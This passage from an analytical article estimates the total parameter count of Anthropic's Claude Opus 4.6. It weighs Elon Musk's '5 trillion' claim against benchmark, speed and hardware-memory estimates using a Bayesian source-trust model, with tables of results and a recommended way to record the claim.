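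However, allowing for refusals doesn't bring the estimates close to 5 trillion. When Li deducted two points for each wrong answer, which favours cautious models, his estimate for Opus 4.7 rose only to 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.1 trillion for the same model after correcting the April method, though they aren't confident in their corrected figures. They also found an opposite bias, which would make Claude look larger than it is. On questions about researchers, Claude models earned full marks about 16 percentage points more often than the typical developer's models, perhaps because they tend to cite evidence at length.

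Speed is another check on size, but it mainly reflects the number of active parameters. If the speed of Opus implied 100 billion active parameters, the total would be 3.4 trillion at Qwen4-Max's ratio of active to total parameters, but 1.8 trillion at that of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. The speed also depends on how Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic sells Opus 5 in a normal mode at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and in a faster mode at twice the price. Estimating size separately from the speed of each mode could give two different sizes for the same model.

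Hardware memory gives a rough guide to a model's total parameter count. A commenter in the same online discussion assumed that Anthropic had designed Opus 4 for a rack of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips with 6 terabytes of memory. As a rule of thumb, a model runs efficiently when its weights fill no more than half the memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations. That allows 3 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 6 trillion at half a byte. Anthropic could still have built a smaller model or accepted higher costs for a larger one.

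### Combining the evidence

The informed-or-uninformed source model needs four inputs, all of them judgments:

- Before Musk's claim, the forecaster's median for Opus 4.6 is 2 trillion parameters, with about two thirds of the probability between 0.9 and 4.5 trillion. That median lies between the largest open model in Li's comparison, at 1.6 trillion, and the memory-based figure of 3 trillion.
- If Musk is informed, his figure is typically within a factor of 1.4 of the truth (a standard deviation of 0.15 on the base-10 logarithmic scale).
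- If he is uninformed, he picks a number from a distribution centred on 3.2 trillion, with a standard deviation of 0.4.
- Li's revised estimate of 1.6 trillion is within a factor of 5 of the truth 90 percent of the time. Li's own factor is 3.2, but refusals and the shortage of very large open models justify a wider one.

Musk's claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.69 for the hypothesis that he is informed, because 5 trillion is well above what the forecaster expected but not unusual for a guess. Li's estimate multiplies those odds by a further 0.77. The results depend on how much the forecaster trusted Musk at the start:

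| Starting trust | Final trust | Median after Musk's claim | Median after Li's estimate as well | 90 percent range | Chance of 4 to 6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 0.12 | 2.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.7–5.5 trillion | 11% |
| Middle (0.5) | 0.35 | 3.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 0.7–5.9 trillion | 19% |
| High (0.8) | 0.68 | 4.0 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 1.0–6.3 trillion | 30% |

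At low trust, the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out, and the forecaster's estimate stays at the original 2 trillion. At high trust, Musk's claim raises the median considerably, but the chance that he is right to within 1 trillion is still only 30 percent, up from 11 percent before his claim.

The middle row seems the most reasonable. The unexplained source and the round fractions are reasons not to place high trust in the claim. Low trust would mean four-to-one odds that he was guessing, which is hard to justify for the head of a company that competes with Anthropic for staff and suppliers.

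Other inputs can matter as much as trust. This table changes one at a time and keeps starting trust at 0.5:

| Change | Median for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 trillion |
| Use Li's April estimate and its stated error range | 4.2 trillion |
| Double Li's revised estimate to allow for refusals | 3.4 trillion |
| Start from a median of 1 trillion instead of 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Assume that an informed Musk would exaggerate by half | 2.5 trillion |

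Musk's motive affects the estimate least. If he tends to exaggerate by half, his figure of 5 trillion parameters points to about 3.3 trillion. That is closer to what the forecaster expected, which makes it seem more likely that Musk knows the real size, so final trust in his claim rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The higher trust nearly offsets the effect of the lower figure on the estimate.

The starting median matters most and has the weakest support: a few open models and a guess about hardware. A forecaster who started at 1 trillion would also have good arguments. The choice between Li's two versions is easier because Benjamin and Lawrence identified a specific fault in the first.

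The conflict is between a precise figure from someone who may know nothing about the model's size and a measurement that is open to inspection but very imprecise. Better evidence about Musk's source could resolve much of it. If a reporter established that the figure came from someone who had worked on Opus, starting trust might rise to 0.95 and the median to 3.8 trillion. If Musk turned out to have taken the number from a forum, his claim would carry no weight and the median would be 1.8 trillion. Another article repeating "5T" would change the estimate very little.

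### What to write down

A forecaster who needs the figure should record the claim and the estimate separately, so that either can change without the other:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Elon Musk, 9 April 2026: Grok has 0.5 trillion parameters and is half the size of Sonnet and a tenth the size of Opus |
| Missing details | Versions of Sonnet and Opus, total or active parameters, source |
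| Reading adopted | Total parameters of Opus 4.6 |
| Status | Grok confirmed; Sonnet and Opus unresolved |
| Interest | Gains if Opus seems large |
| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Median 2.6 trillion, 90 percent range 0.7 to 5.9 trillion |
| Chance of more than 3 trillion | 42 percent |
| Would settle it | A statement from Anthropic about this version, or direct inspection of the model |
| Would change the estimate | Evidence of where Musk got the figure, or a size test that handles refusals better |

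In the Admiralty code, the claim about Opus would get F3, meaning that the source has no record on this subject and the information is possibly true. The table is longer but more useful because it includes a probability that the forecaster can score if the size ever becomes public. It also includes the version number, which matters because Anthropic has released several newer models since April, and people would soon attribute a figure filed under "Opus" alone to the wrong model.
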